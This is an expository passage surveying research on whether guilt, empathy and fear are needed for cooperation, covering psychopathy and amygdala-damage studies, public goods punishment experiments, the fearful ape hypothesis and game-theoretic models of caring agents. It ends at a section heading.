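Whether a game is announced matters for Frank's argument because people who know about it can discuss what they will do. Manson and colleagues note that players then have to detect liars, and that most people in such games are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other to. If two such players exchange promises, each may predict the other correctly because the conversation gave both a reason to cooperate, not because either has read the other's character. On the other hand, would-be cheats have no reason to pretend before an unannounced game, so one might have expected them to be easier to detect there. Perhaps character shows mainly when people have to commit themselves to something. In a study by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt, people who smiled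 more while promising to cooperate were more likely to do so than people who showed contempt, which is consistent with this idea.

### Reputation and commitments that nobody has to feel

Some of the cooperation in these experiments may come from concern for reputation. The players were often students at the same university, and Sparks and colleagues doubt that an experimenter's assurances convince people they won't meet again. Even pictures of eyes can make participants more cooperative. After talking for half an hour, a student might cooperate in case the two meet again, and anyone who correctly predicted that choice would be detecting prudence.

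Reputation cannot replace guilt in the restaurant example, though, because a partner who was honest only out of prudence would cheat if he were certain he wouldn't be caught. Reputation might still explain why guilt exists. People often misjudge whether anyone will find out, so a feeling that stops them from cheating even when they think they are safe could protect their reputations on average. Guilt would then have evolved because of reputation, but it would also keep people honest when their reputations are not at risk. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, since none of them measures what keeps a cooperator from defecting.

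Another objection is that Frank's argument requires a commitment that others can see, which need not come from emotion. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that she will identify him. She would promise silence, but once free she would have no reason to keep her promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to him a terrible crime of her own, so that each could expose the other. This would make her promise believable even if she felt no loyalty to him, though Prospect notes that few victims have such a crime to confess.

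Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective from objective commitment in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*. Guilt is a subjective commitment because it binds people through their own motives, while Schelling's confession is an objective one because it changes what happens to them if they break their word. Objective commitment needs no emotion, but a penalty works only if somebody can discover the offence. The kidnapper would know at once that the victim had talked, whereas the friends in the restaurant would never know about the false accounts. They could hire an auditor, but that would solve the problem by making cheating detectable.

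When cheating can't be detected, each partner has to rely on the other's disposition not to cheat. In people, that disposition may have to be an emotion or something close to one, such as a firmly held principle. Frank's argument does not show that other kinds of agents must feel this disposition. A fixed rule against cheating would work as well if others could verify it, for instance by reading a program's code.

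### Displays of emotion that cost an agent nothing

A human blush is informative only to the extent that honest people and cheats blush differently. Software can easily display a blush, and people respond to it anyway. *Does seeing someone blush make us trust them more?* quotes the abstract of a 2011 experiment in which 196 people played a computerised prisoner's dilemma with a virtual opponent who defected in the second round. They then saw a photograph of the opponent, either blushing or not. Participants entrusted more money to the blushing opponent and thought her less likely to defect again. But the experimenters chose the picture, so the blush was not evidence of what the opponent would do next.

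Gestures can mislead people in the same way. Manson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people expected a humanoid robot to share less with them when its operators made it perform the four supposedly untrustworthy gestures. People learn to read faces and postures from other people, whose outward signs may be connected to their inner states. They seem to apply the same habits to machines, even though a designer can pair any display with any behaviour.

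Agents that communicate only in writing give people even less to go on. Chen and Houser had observers judge written messages, and within each of two categories of message, the observers could not tell which senders would keep their word. If human writers' sincerity is this hard to detect, a program's warm apology is poor evidence that it will behave better. If five sixths of the agents a person deals with are honest, and honest and exploitative agents apologise equally well, then the chance that an agent is honest is still five sixths after it apologises.

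An agent that wants human trust would have to offer something that an exploitative agent could not offer as easily, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats or records that its partner can check. Reliable records would make inspection easier. In the version of Frank's model with goggles, halving the points lost to inspection from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the opportunists' share from a sixth to a twelfth. An effortless display of remorse doesn't make inspection easier, and people who mistake it for evidence may inspect less, which makes them easier to cheat.

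## People with little empathy or little fear

Frank's argument implies that people who feel little guilt or sympathy should cheat more than others when cheating serves their interests, but cooperate about as much as anyone when cooperation does. Psychopathy offers a way to test this because it combines shallow emotions with intact intelligence. Wonderly notes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that psychopaths typically score at or above average on intelligence tests and can work out how to get what they want, yet seem profoundly impaired in moral reasoning.

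Psychopathic traits include callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. Researchers increasingly treat these traits as a matter of degree, which is why many experiments use students who fill in a questionnaire. One such questionnaire, the Levenson scale, has 26 statements such as "I often admire a really clever scam". It gives separate scores for primary psychopathy, which covers callousness and manipulation, and secondary psychopathy, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

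### Psychopathic traits in the prisoner's dilemma

Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 15 men and 15 women while they played two prisoner's dilemma games of 20 rounds each. Their opponent was a program that always returned cooperation and retaliated against 67 percent of defections, much like generous tit for tat with q = 1/3. The participants believed they were playing against people they had just met.

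Across all 30 players, psychopathy scores did not predict how often people cooperated. But men who scored higher on the Levenson scale cooperated less and were more likely to break off mutual cooperation. High scorers also showed less activity in the amygdala, a brain region that helps people learn from unpleasant events, after a partner exploited them. The team concluded that low scorers are emotionally biased towards cooperation and need effort to overcome this, while high scorers have the opposite bias. However, the link with behaviour depends on 15 men, and brain scans do not show what anyone felt.

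Experiments with diagnosed psychopaths have found a much larger difference. In 2008 Andreas Mokros's team compared 24 male psychiatric inpatients with 24 men from the general population, and the odds of defection were almost eight times as high among the patients. The patients also earned more. However, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) point out in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* that the opponent was a program that played tit for two tats. Tester exploited this rule in Axelrod's second tournament by defecting every other move. With the usual payoffs, alternating in this way earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while steady cooperation earns 3. The patients may have profited because nothing in the game penalised moderate cheating. Noll, Endrass and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, found low cooperation among bank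 traders too, so it is not limited to people with a diagnosis.

*The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits on Point Gains* describes games in which 177 undergraduates played against programs that ranged from very harsh to very lenient. Balbuena and colleagues report that fearless dominance, the part of psychopathy that involves little fear of other people, is an advantage against forgiving opponents and a disadvantage against harsh ones.

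Their own experiment used human opponents. Sixty male students played 40 rounds in pairs for money, with payoffs of 5, 2.5, 1 and 0. The researchers had chosen 31 from the top quarter of scores on the Levenson scale and 29 from the bottom quarter, and they expected the high scorers to defect more. High scorers' estimated odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of low scorers, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 2.47, so the experiment could not show whether the groups differed. In the first round or after a partner had cooperated, high scorers defected 42 percent of the time and low scorers 45 percent. After a partner had defected, the figures were 78 and 68 percent. High scorers therefore retaliated more readily, so they probably did not lack anger, whatever other feelings they lacked.

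The wider literature is just as mixed. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an early study in which men with strong psychopathic traits were no more likely to defect than others, and later studies in which male prisoners with such traits cooperated less. The studies differ in how severe the participants' traits are and in how much defection the opponents tolerate. Impulsiveness may also explain some of the defection, since someone who gives little weight to the next round has less reason to cooperate, however much they feel for their partner.

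### Defection that depends on the relationship

Gervais and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, asked whether people with psychopathic traits defect on everyone or choose their victims. They studied the 105 students whose small talk Manson and colleagues later analysed. After the conversation, each student could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. The game was a one-round prisoner's dilemma, since keeping the money left a player $3 better off whatever the partner did.

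Students with high primary psychopathy scores were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them, or with whom they had found no common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or academic subject. Gervais and colleagues interpret common ground as a sign that the two might meet again. On this reading, high scorers cooperated when a relationship seemed likely to be valuable and defected when it did not. Low scorers were less selective, as one would expect if sympathy or guilt makes people cooperate even with a stranger who has nothing to offer them.

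PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021) also reports that the other players were no more likely to defect on high scorers, or to predict that they would defect. This seems to count against Frank's claim that people can recognise a cheat. It does not show that high scorers were especially good at disguising themselves, because the players' guesses were no better than chance for anyone.

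Selective defection contradicts an older view that primary psychopaths always cheat. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* attributes that view to Mealey, who also argued that constant cheating fails in the long run because others stop dealing with known cheaters. A calculating person would therefore do better to cheat selectively, but the evidence that high scorers do so is inconsistent. In the hypothetical games of *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people with high primary psychopathy scores offered strangers less even when the stranger could punish them, and they tended to offer friends less too. No real money or friendship was at stake, which may have removed a calculating person's reasons to behave well.

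### Amygdala damage and trust

Psychopathy usually combines little empathy with little fear. Damage to the amygdala comes closer to removing fear alone. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes a woman, SM, whose amygdala was damaged on both sides of her brain. The researchers exposed her to live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films, but she never reported more than minimal fear.

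Researchers have used the trust game to study how people with such damage cooperate. One player, the investor, decides how much money to send to a second player, the recipient. The experimenter multiplies the amount, often by three, and the recipient decides how much to return. An investor who sends $10 and gets back $15 of the resulting $30 gains $5. If the recipient keeps everything, the investor loses $10, so fear of exploitation favours sending nothing.

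People with amygdala damage tended to become more benevolent after a partner betrayed them, as Koscik and Tranel (2010) found in *The human amygdala is necessary for developing and expressing normal interpersonal trust*. Patients with damage elsewhere in the brain responded ambivalently to both trust and betrayal. Koscik and Tranel warn that this benevolence could make people easier to exploit.

Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013), in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, tested people with damage only to the basolateral part of the amygdala. These people invested nearly twice as much in strangers as healthy participants did. They did not expect higher returns or think people more trustworthy, and they were not unusually willing to take risks outside social situations. Van Honk and colleagues therefore argue that these people were not investing to make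 money.

*Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) reports on five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that can damage the basolateral amygdala. When they could not expect anything back, they shared less overall than healthy people, and their willingness to share fell more steeply as the recipient became more socially distant. Differences in empathy did not explain the result. This suggests that the damage does not simply make people kinder.

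A possible explanation is that the damage makes it harder to adapt to how the other person behaves. *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning* describes a repeated trust game in which five people with basolateral damage completely failed to adapt to their partners' behaviour, while healthy players adapted. An investor who cannot learn from betrayal will keep sending money, which looks like generosity. When someone only has to divide a sum of money, the same difficulty need not lead them to give any away.

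The location of the damage may matter too. *Basolateral and central amygdala orchestrate how we learn whom to trust* reports that, in healthy volunteers, different parts of the amygdala were especially active in different phases of a trust game. Losing one part could have different effects from losing all of it. Damage to a region at the front of the brain can also make people more trusting. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* suggests that these patients fail to anticipate how bad betrayal would feel. However, an earlier study that let investors choose only between trusting and not trusting found no difference.

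None of the trust games supports the idea that people cooperate only because they are afraid. If anything, investors with amygdala damage cooperated too readily. They lacked the response to betrayal that makes cheating unprofitable, so cheats would do well among people like them, as they do among unconditional cooperators. Fear may therefore help sustain cooperation by making people wary of those who have cheated them. But the damage affects learning as well as feeling, so a program that learned from betrayal without any feeling might be just as well protected.

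### Autism and concern for reasons

Philosophers have often described autistic people, like psychopaths, as lacking empathy. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Jeanette Kennett (2002) argues that a lack of empathy can't explain why psychopaths are indifferent to morality, because many autistic people have a strong sense of duty and care about treating others well. She draws the Kantian conclusion that the core of moral agency is a concern to act on reasons. Someone who can't tell from a friend's face that a remark was hurtful can still ask, and can treat the answer as a reason to apologise.

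Critics object that this argument uses "empathy" in two senses: working out what others think or feel (perspective-taking) and being moved by what they feel (affective empathy). Many autistic people find perspective-taking hard but may still be upset by another's distress once they know about it. Psychopaths, by contrast, often understand people well enough to manipulate them but are little moved by their suffering. If the critics are right, autistic people are not an example of morality without affective empathy.

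Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) also disputes that autistic people lack the kind of empathy that matters morally, and argues that non-autistic people often have little empathy for autistic people. If so, it would be a mistake to treat a failure of understanding between the two groups as a deficit in only one of them. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* accepts that many autistic people understand morality and are rightly held accountable for their actions, and looks for the explanation in differences between autism and psychopathy.

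Kennett's example of asking and reasoning still holds despite the criticism, but it supports a narrower conclusion. People can treat others well without understanding them quickly and intuitively, because explicit questions and rules can partly replace that intuition. Shared feeling may still give them the motive to ask.

### Altruism in ordinary players

Ordinary people also differ in how much they care about others. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) examined whether more generous people cooperate more. They analysed repeated prisoner's dilemmas played by 278 people, mostly students, in which another round followed with probability 7/8. Cooperating meant giving up 2 units so the partner would gain 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. The computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8.

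When the partner gained only 3 units, these errors made constant defection the only equilibrium. Without errors, GRIM could have sustained cooperation, because the chance of another round was high enough. The larger gains in the other groups made cooperative equilibria possible. Most participants then played a dictator game, in which they could give any part of $6 to a stranger who would otherwise receive nothing. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

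In the groups where constant defection was the only equilibrium, people who gave money to the stranger cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more in the repeated game. In the other groups the difference was about 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. People who gave nothing were more likely to defect constantly when cooperation did not pay, but if anything less likely to when cooperation did pay. This is close to what Frank's argument predicts, that concern for others matters mainly where self-interest does not support cooperation.

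Dreber and colleagues also calculated what players would do if they added a fraction of their partner's points to their own, as the caring agent in the first section does. A fraction of 0.22 fitted behaviour fairly well when the partner gained 3 units. The same fraction predicted too much cooperation when the partner gained 8, because many people who would have earned more by cooperating defected anyway. The researchers suspect that these people had not learned how much they could gain by cooperating.

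When players were asked why they cooperated, between 69 and 88 percent, depending on the situation, rated earning the most points in the long run above each of the other motives: helping their partner, doing the right thing and not upsetting their partner. But players who gave more weight to not upsetting their partner also cooperated more overall, even where cooperation was to their advantage, so feelings for the partner may have played some part. The difference between the groups is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Only 72 people were in the group where cooperation was not to their advantage, and the difference between that group and the others became statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and gender. Also, someone who keeps $6 in a laboratory may still care a lot about a friend.

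### One person and a whole population

A person who cooperates without feeling a particular emotion may depend on other people who feel it. A trader who feels no guilt may keep every contract because angry customers would complain and honest judges would enforce the law. If nobody felt anger or guilt, customers might not bother to complain and judges might take bribes, so the trader would have less reason to be honest. The fact that one person can cooperate without an emotion is therefore not evidence that a whole population could.

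Experiments that vary the mix of people come closer to testing this. In *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019) put 190 students into small groups, some made up only of people with low psychopathy scores and others half low and half high. According to Balbuena and colleagues, groups with a larger share of high scorers cooperated less.

Balbuena and colleagues also simulated larger populations. They gave simulated players the defection rates of the study's high and low scorers, and added tit for tat as another strategy. The table shows the average points each row's player earns over 40 rounds.

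| | Against a low scorer | Against a high scorer | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low scorer** | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| **High scorer** | 81 | 75 | 78 |
| **Tit for tat** | 78 | 74 | 100 |

Without tit for tat, the population faces a prisoner's dilemma. High scorers earn one point more than low scorers against either type, so they spread. Yet a population of high scorers earns 75 points per pairing, while a population of low scorers earns 80. The one-point advantage is small and depends on how 60 students happened to play. Both types score well below the 100 points that steady cooperation would earn, though above the 40 from constant defection. At these rates, two low scorers would eventually cooperate on about 42 percent of their moves and two high scorers on about 34 percent.

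Strict reciprocity mattered much more than the difference between high and low scorers. Tit for tat began as 5 percent of the population and drove out both other types in all 50 simulations. When the researchers replaced it with a laxer version, which defected without provocation 15 percent of the time and did not retaliate against 15 percent of defections, high scorers took over every time. However, the simulated players had fixed defection rates, while real people with psychopathic traits seem to adapt to their partners.

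Even the high scorers were far from lacking empathy. They averaged about 66 on a scale from 26 to 104, whose midpoint is 65. They had also grown up among people who rewarded honesty and punished cheating, and may have learned habits of cooperation that a society of people like them would not have taught.

Strong psychopathic traits are more common in prison than outside it. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, inmates cooperated in 55 percent of their choices in a prisoner's dilemma and rewarded the other player's trust in about two thirds of their choices in a trust game. Balbuena and colleagues report that inmates with higher psychopathy scores cooperated and reciprocated less. These games involve small sums of money, so they don't measure the worst that people can do to one another. *Is it good to be bad?* (2022), a review of whether psychopathic traits are adaptive,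 notes that psychopaths account for a large proportion of the severe and violent crimes committed by prisoners. Most inmates are not psychopaths, and guards watch all of them, so prison studies cannot show how a population with little empathy would behave if it had to enforce its own rules.

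## Fear in human cooperation, from punishment to the fearful ape hypothesis

Most groups have no guards, so their members discipline one another by complaining, withholding favours or refusing to deal with cheats, all of which take effort. Economists have studied this in public goods games, which extend the prisoner's dilemma to more than two players.

### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who had contributed nothing, so contributing a token earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each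 kept 20. A free rider who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also punish. After seeing what each member had contributed, they could assign one another up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10 percent of the recipient's earnings for that round. Punishers paid 1 token to give someone one point, 4 tokens for three points and 30 for all ten. In some sessions the same four "partners" stayed together, while in others the computer put "strangers" into new groups after every round. Even partners could not track an individual from round to round, because the screen listed the other members in random order.

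The option to punish made a large difference. It would have made none if all the players had cared only about their own tokens and had known this about one another. Nobody would have paid to punish in the last round and, since everyone would have expected this, nobody would have paid to punish in any earlier round either.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
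|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students who began without punishment raised their contributions sharply in the first round that allowed it, before they had experienced any, so they must have expected free riding to cost them more. Experience mattered too, since partners who lost earnings to punishment after contributing less than everything contributed more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

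The experiment did not measure whether potential free riders were afraid, but Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people about anger in a questionnaire. Respondents imagined meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs when everyone else had contributed 14 to 18, and rated their anger at an average of 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the others had contributed only 3 to 7 francs, the average was 3.8. People who imagined being the free rider among generous contributors expected even more anger, 6.3. This supports Frank's view that anger makes threats believable, although the people who reported anger were not the ones who paid to punish.

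The threat of punishment probably also reduced the fear of exploitation, as a guaranteed fine does in the prisoner's dilemma. Fehr and Gächter think many players are conditional cooperators who hate being the "sucker". Without punishment, such players can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors.

### How large and how likely a sanction must be

Someone who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 compared with contributing them, whatever the others do. If the others contribute everything, for example, the free rider earns 44 instead of 32. Suppose that contributors never lose anything to punishment. A player who only counts tokens will then contribute if

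probability of punishment × tokens lost > 12.

In the partner groups, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. That many points would take about 30 of a free rider's 44 tokens. Free riding gains a player 12 tokens, so this punishment is enough to deter it if the probability of punishment is above 12/30, or 40 percent. If punishment is certain, one point from each of the other three members is enough, because three points take 13.2 tokens. Each punisher then pays 1 token.

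Less likely punishments have to be larger to deter free riding, so harsher penalties can make up for poor detection only up to the amount the offender has to lose. At a probability of one half, the loss must exceed 24 tokens. At one quarter, it must exceed 48, which is more than the free rider has. Because punishment in this experiment could not take more than a player's earnings from the round, no sanction could deter the free rider if its probability was below 12/44, or about 27 percent.

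The calculation requires only an expected penalty, but fear could still change what people do. Someone who dreads punishment might contribute even when the chance of being punished is only 10 percent, while a bold person might free ride even when it is 60 percent. Dread can therefore make up for weak enforcement, whereas an agent that only calculates will defect whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting.

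### When cooperators are punished too

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and a member could pay 1 token to reduce another member's earnings by 3. Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they were just as harsh on people who had contributed as much as they had or more.

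Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston, and they were lower in cities where students punished cooperators more. Students in Boston contributed 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18 with it, while students in Muscat contributed 10 without it and 9.9 with it. Punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities.

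The earlier calculation helps explain this. If cooperators also risk punishment, the incentive to contribute depends on how much more a free rider expects to lose than a contributor. Suppose free riders expect to lose 15 tokens and contributors nothing. Contributing then leaves a person better off, because 15 is more than the 12 tokens gained by free riding. If contributors come to expect a loss of 6 tokens, the difference falls to 9 and free riding is again the better choice, even though the group punishes more than before. A general fear of punishment therefore doesn't promote cooperation unless people can reduce their risk by cooperating.

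Revenge seems to be one reason people punish cooperators. Across all the cities, students who lost more tokens to punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but may have guessed that it was the high contributors. The anger that makes a threat of punishment believable can therefore also turn people against those who punish. Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that private punishment works best alongside courts and police that people trust.

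### Whether punishment is worth what it destroys

Punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished, so contributions can rise while earnings fall. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the option to punish reduced earnings by roughly 40 percent in the first round. Among partners, the option began to raise earnings in the fourth round, and by the tenth round earnings were about 20 percent higher than without it. Among strangers, earnings took nine rounds to become higher with the option than without it.

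Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton then tested games of 50 rounds. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that players earned much more with punishment than without it. They contributed more and rarely needed to punish. Gächter's explanation was that everybody behaves nicely "because they fear punishment", though expecting to lose tokens would have the same effect even without fear. Cooperation became less secure near the end, when, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, players took chances or punished with impunity.

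Even in long games, punishment may not always raise group earnings. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which it is less likely to do so, even in the long run, when players have more punishment strategies to choose from.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test so far in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and the cost of punishing. In their main set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. But it reduced earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

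The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. Depending on the rules of the game, it reduced earnings on this scale by as much as 44 percent or raised them by as much as 43 percent. In a second set of games, with more groups for each set of rules, the range was from a 44 percent loss to a 29 percent gain. The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could communicate. Communication also affected how much the results of punishment improved in longer games. The threat of punishment raises cooperation fairly reliably, but it may leave the group poorer.

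### The fearful ape hypothesis

The punishment experiments concern fear as a deterrent to cheating. In *The human fear paradox*, the psychologist Grossmann (2022) proposes that feeling fear has also promoted cooperation, because fearful people receive help from others. Psychologists usually regard a fearful temperament as a risk factor for anxiety and depression, but it would be odd for humans to have evolved to be more fearful than other apes if fear only did harm. Grossmann's explanation, the fearful ape hypothesis, starts from how humans raise children.

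Humans are the only great apes that share childcare widely. In traditional societies, people other than the mother provide about 43 percent of infant care on average. Grossmann argues that infants who showed more fear received more care and protection from these helpers, and so were more likely to survive. Because fearfulness is fairly stable through life, these infants tended to become fearful adults. Such adults notice fear in others more readily and want to approach and help, much as a parent responds to an infant's cry. Their care made fearfulness useful to the next generation. Grossmann thinks this process began with *Homo erectus* about 1.8 million years ago.

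Grossmann's main evidence that humans are unusually fearful is a 2011 experiment that compared chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans with children aged two and a half. The children avoided unfamiliar objects and people, while the chimpanzees and orangutans were attracted to them and the bonobos were indifferent. The children also avoided them when their parents were absent and when the experimenters removed physical barriers. However, Grossmann acknowledges that the strangers were all human, so only the children were reacting to their own species. Apes may react differently to strangers of their own species. Bonobos, for instance, will share food with bonobos they don't know.

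Other studies connect sensitivity to fear with helping. In one, infants' brain responses and attention to frightened faces at seven months predicted how much they helped others at 14 months. Preschoolers in India and Germany who turned more quickly towards frightened faces shared more in a dictator game. People who had donated a kidney to a stranger were unusually sensitive to such faces, while psychopaths were unusually insensitive. But another study found no direct link between infants' attention to frightened faces at seven months and their helping at 24 months.

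Most of this evidence concerns noticing fear in other people, which is closer to empathy than to being afraid. Sensitivity to others' distress might lead people to help even if they aren't fearful themselves. Grossmann therefore needs evidence that being fearful and being sensitive to others' fear go together. He cites a study in which seven-month-olds' own fearfulness was related to how their brains processed frightened faces. Fearful children also tend to be better at perspective-taking.

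In a study of moral development, children aged two to four who were more fearful themselves also showed more guilt when they had caused harm, and those who showed more guilt were less likely to break rules at five or six. Fear may therefore promote cooperation partly through guilt. Grossmann notes, however, that avoiding harm is different from helping, so the link through guilt cannot explain why sensitivity to others' fear predicts helping.

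The hypothesis predicts that fearful children should fare better when more people share their care. Grossmann cites a long-term study in China, where more fearful young children later cooperated more and got on better with their peers. In individualistic Western societies, however, researchers have linked early fearfulness with later anxiety. But China and the West differ in many ways besides childcare, and Grossmann agrees that the prediction still needs direct tests. He also suggests, more speculatively, that anxious children may be more inclined to cooperate. The hypothesis would be weakened if fearful children cooperated no more than bold ones even where many adults looked after them.

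### Objections to the hypothesis

The journal published 28 commentaries alongside *The human fear paradox*. In one of them, *Conceptualization, context, and comparison are key to understanding the evolution of fear*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2023) argue that there is too little evidence that humans are more fearful than other apes. If they are right, there may be no species difference for shared childcare to explain, though fearfulness could still promote cooperation within human groups.

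Shteynberg (2023) accepts that shared care makes people more likely to notice a child's fear, but argues that it also makes that fear a less accurate sign of danger. Suppose a child is in danger on 5 percent of occasions and always cries out when it is. If it also cries out on 5 percent of safe occasions, about half its cries mean danger. If a more fearful child cries out on 20 percent of safe occasions, only about 21 percent of its cries mean danger. If the carers also halve the danger by keeping watch, that share falls to about 11 percent.

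Carers then have to decide whether to respond to a child who often raises false alarms. Checking may still be worthwhile if the harm they could prevent is more than about nine times as bad as the trouble of checking. But repeated false alarms exhaust people, and Shteynberg suggests that children might win affection better by expressing emotions that cause carers less stress. Shteynberg also points out that children with responsive carers are less fearful. This complicates Grossmann's argument, because the care that fear attracts may reduce the fear.

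*Are we virtuously caring or just anxious?*, a commentary, suggests that children might cooperate because they are anxious rather than because extra care has made them more caring. For example, an anxious child might share a toy to avoid another child's anger. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether fearful children cooperate more even without extra care.

Grossmann replied with a revised version of the hypothesis in *Extending and refining the fearful ape hypothesis* (2023). He had already anticipated some of the objections in his original article, where he called the comparisons between species sparse, asked for more research on apes, and allowed that fearfulness can be harmful where care is scarce. That doesn't answer Shteynberg's argument, which applies where care is plentiful.

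### Fear as a cause of conflict

Another commentary, *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression, and dominance complementarity*, describes what fear can do among adults. People who fear exploitation may refuse to work with others, and people who fear an attack may strike first. People who want power may respond to someone else's fear by dominating that person instead of helping.

Pre-emptive attacks can happen even when nobody wants to gain by aggression, as Hobbes saw. Suppose two neighbours each get 4 points if neither attacks, 3 for attacking a neighbour who stays peaceful, 2 if both attack, and 0 for staying peaceful when the other attacks. Neither would attack if certain that the other would not. But if each thinks the other will attack with probability q, staying peaceful is worth 4(1 − q) on average and attacking is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q. Attacking is better when q is above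 one third, so two neighbours who each think an attack is more likely than that will fight and get 2 points each instead of 4.

Felt fear can make such fights more likely if frightened people overestimate the danger. But an agent that felt nothing would also attack if it thought the probability of being attacked was above one third. Calming people therefore helps only to the extent that their fears are exaggerated. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a guaranteed fine of more than 2 points for attacking would prevent attacks whatever the neighbours believed.

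These dangers are compatible with Grossmann's hypothesis, because fear can start fights between neighbours and still attract care in families. A frightened rival may be dangerous, but an adult has little to lose by approaching a frightened baby, who cannot cheat or attack the people who look after it.

Only Grossmann's hypothesis is mainly about felt fear, and much of its evidence concerns the ability to notice fear in others. The punishment experiments show that people contribute more when they expect to be punished for free riding, whether or not they dread it. People who withdraw or strike first may be frightened, but fear in the game-theoretic sense, the expectation of being exploited, can be enough to make them do so. If people stopped feeling fear but still foresaw consequences, sanctions could still deter them and distrust could still make them fight. Infants would lose a way of calling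 for help, and it is unclear whether they would grow up less cooperative.

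## Simulated populations given guilt or empathy

Researchers can add an emotion-like rule, which they call "empathy", "guilt" or "anger", to simulated agents and see whether the agents cooperate more, though they cannot remove an emotion from a whole society. To judge the results, it helps to ask whether the name stands for anything beyond the rule, and whether agents without the rule had another way to cooperate.

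### The arithmetic of concern

Concern is the simplest rule to add. The caring agent in the first section adds a fraction α of its partner's points to its own. It cooperates with a cooperator when α exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3, and with a defector when α exceeds (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4. It therefore cooperates whatever its partner does once α exceeds 2/3.

Between the two thresholds, concern for the other agent removes fear of exploitation as a reason to defect, but not greed. An agent with an α of 1/2 values cooperating with a defector at 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 and defecting against one at 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so it prefers to cooperate. But it values exploiting a cooperator at 5 and cooperating with one at 3 + 3/2 = 4.5, so it prefers to defect. Two such agents can't settle on mutual cooperation, because each would rather defect once the other cooperates. They can settle on an arrangement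 in which one always cooperates and the other always defects.

The 2/3 threshold is also the lowest δ at which tit for tat deters defection. Defecting gains an agent 2 points and takes 3 from its partner. A caring agent counts a fraction α of that loss as its own. A selfish agent that defects against tit for tat and then returns to cooperating loses 3 points itself one round later, and it values that loss at 3 multiplied by δ. So in this game reciprocity can replace concern exactly, provided the players meet again.

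Concern can produce cooperation even in a single meeting, but it doesn't protect an agent from a partner who lacks it. An agent with an α of 1 that meets one with an α of 0 gets 0 points in every round while the other gets 5. It values this outcome at 5 and mutual defection at only 2, so it has no reason to stop cooperating. If strategies that earn more points spread, agents like this die out just as unconditional cooperators do.

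### Concern combined with prediction

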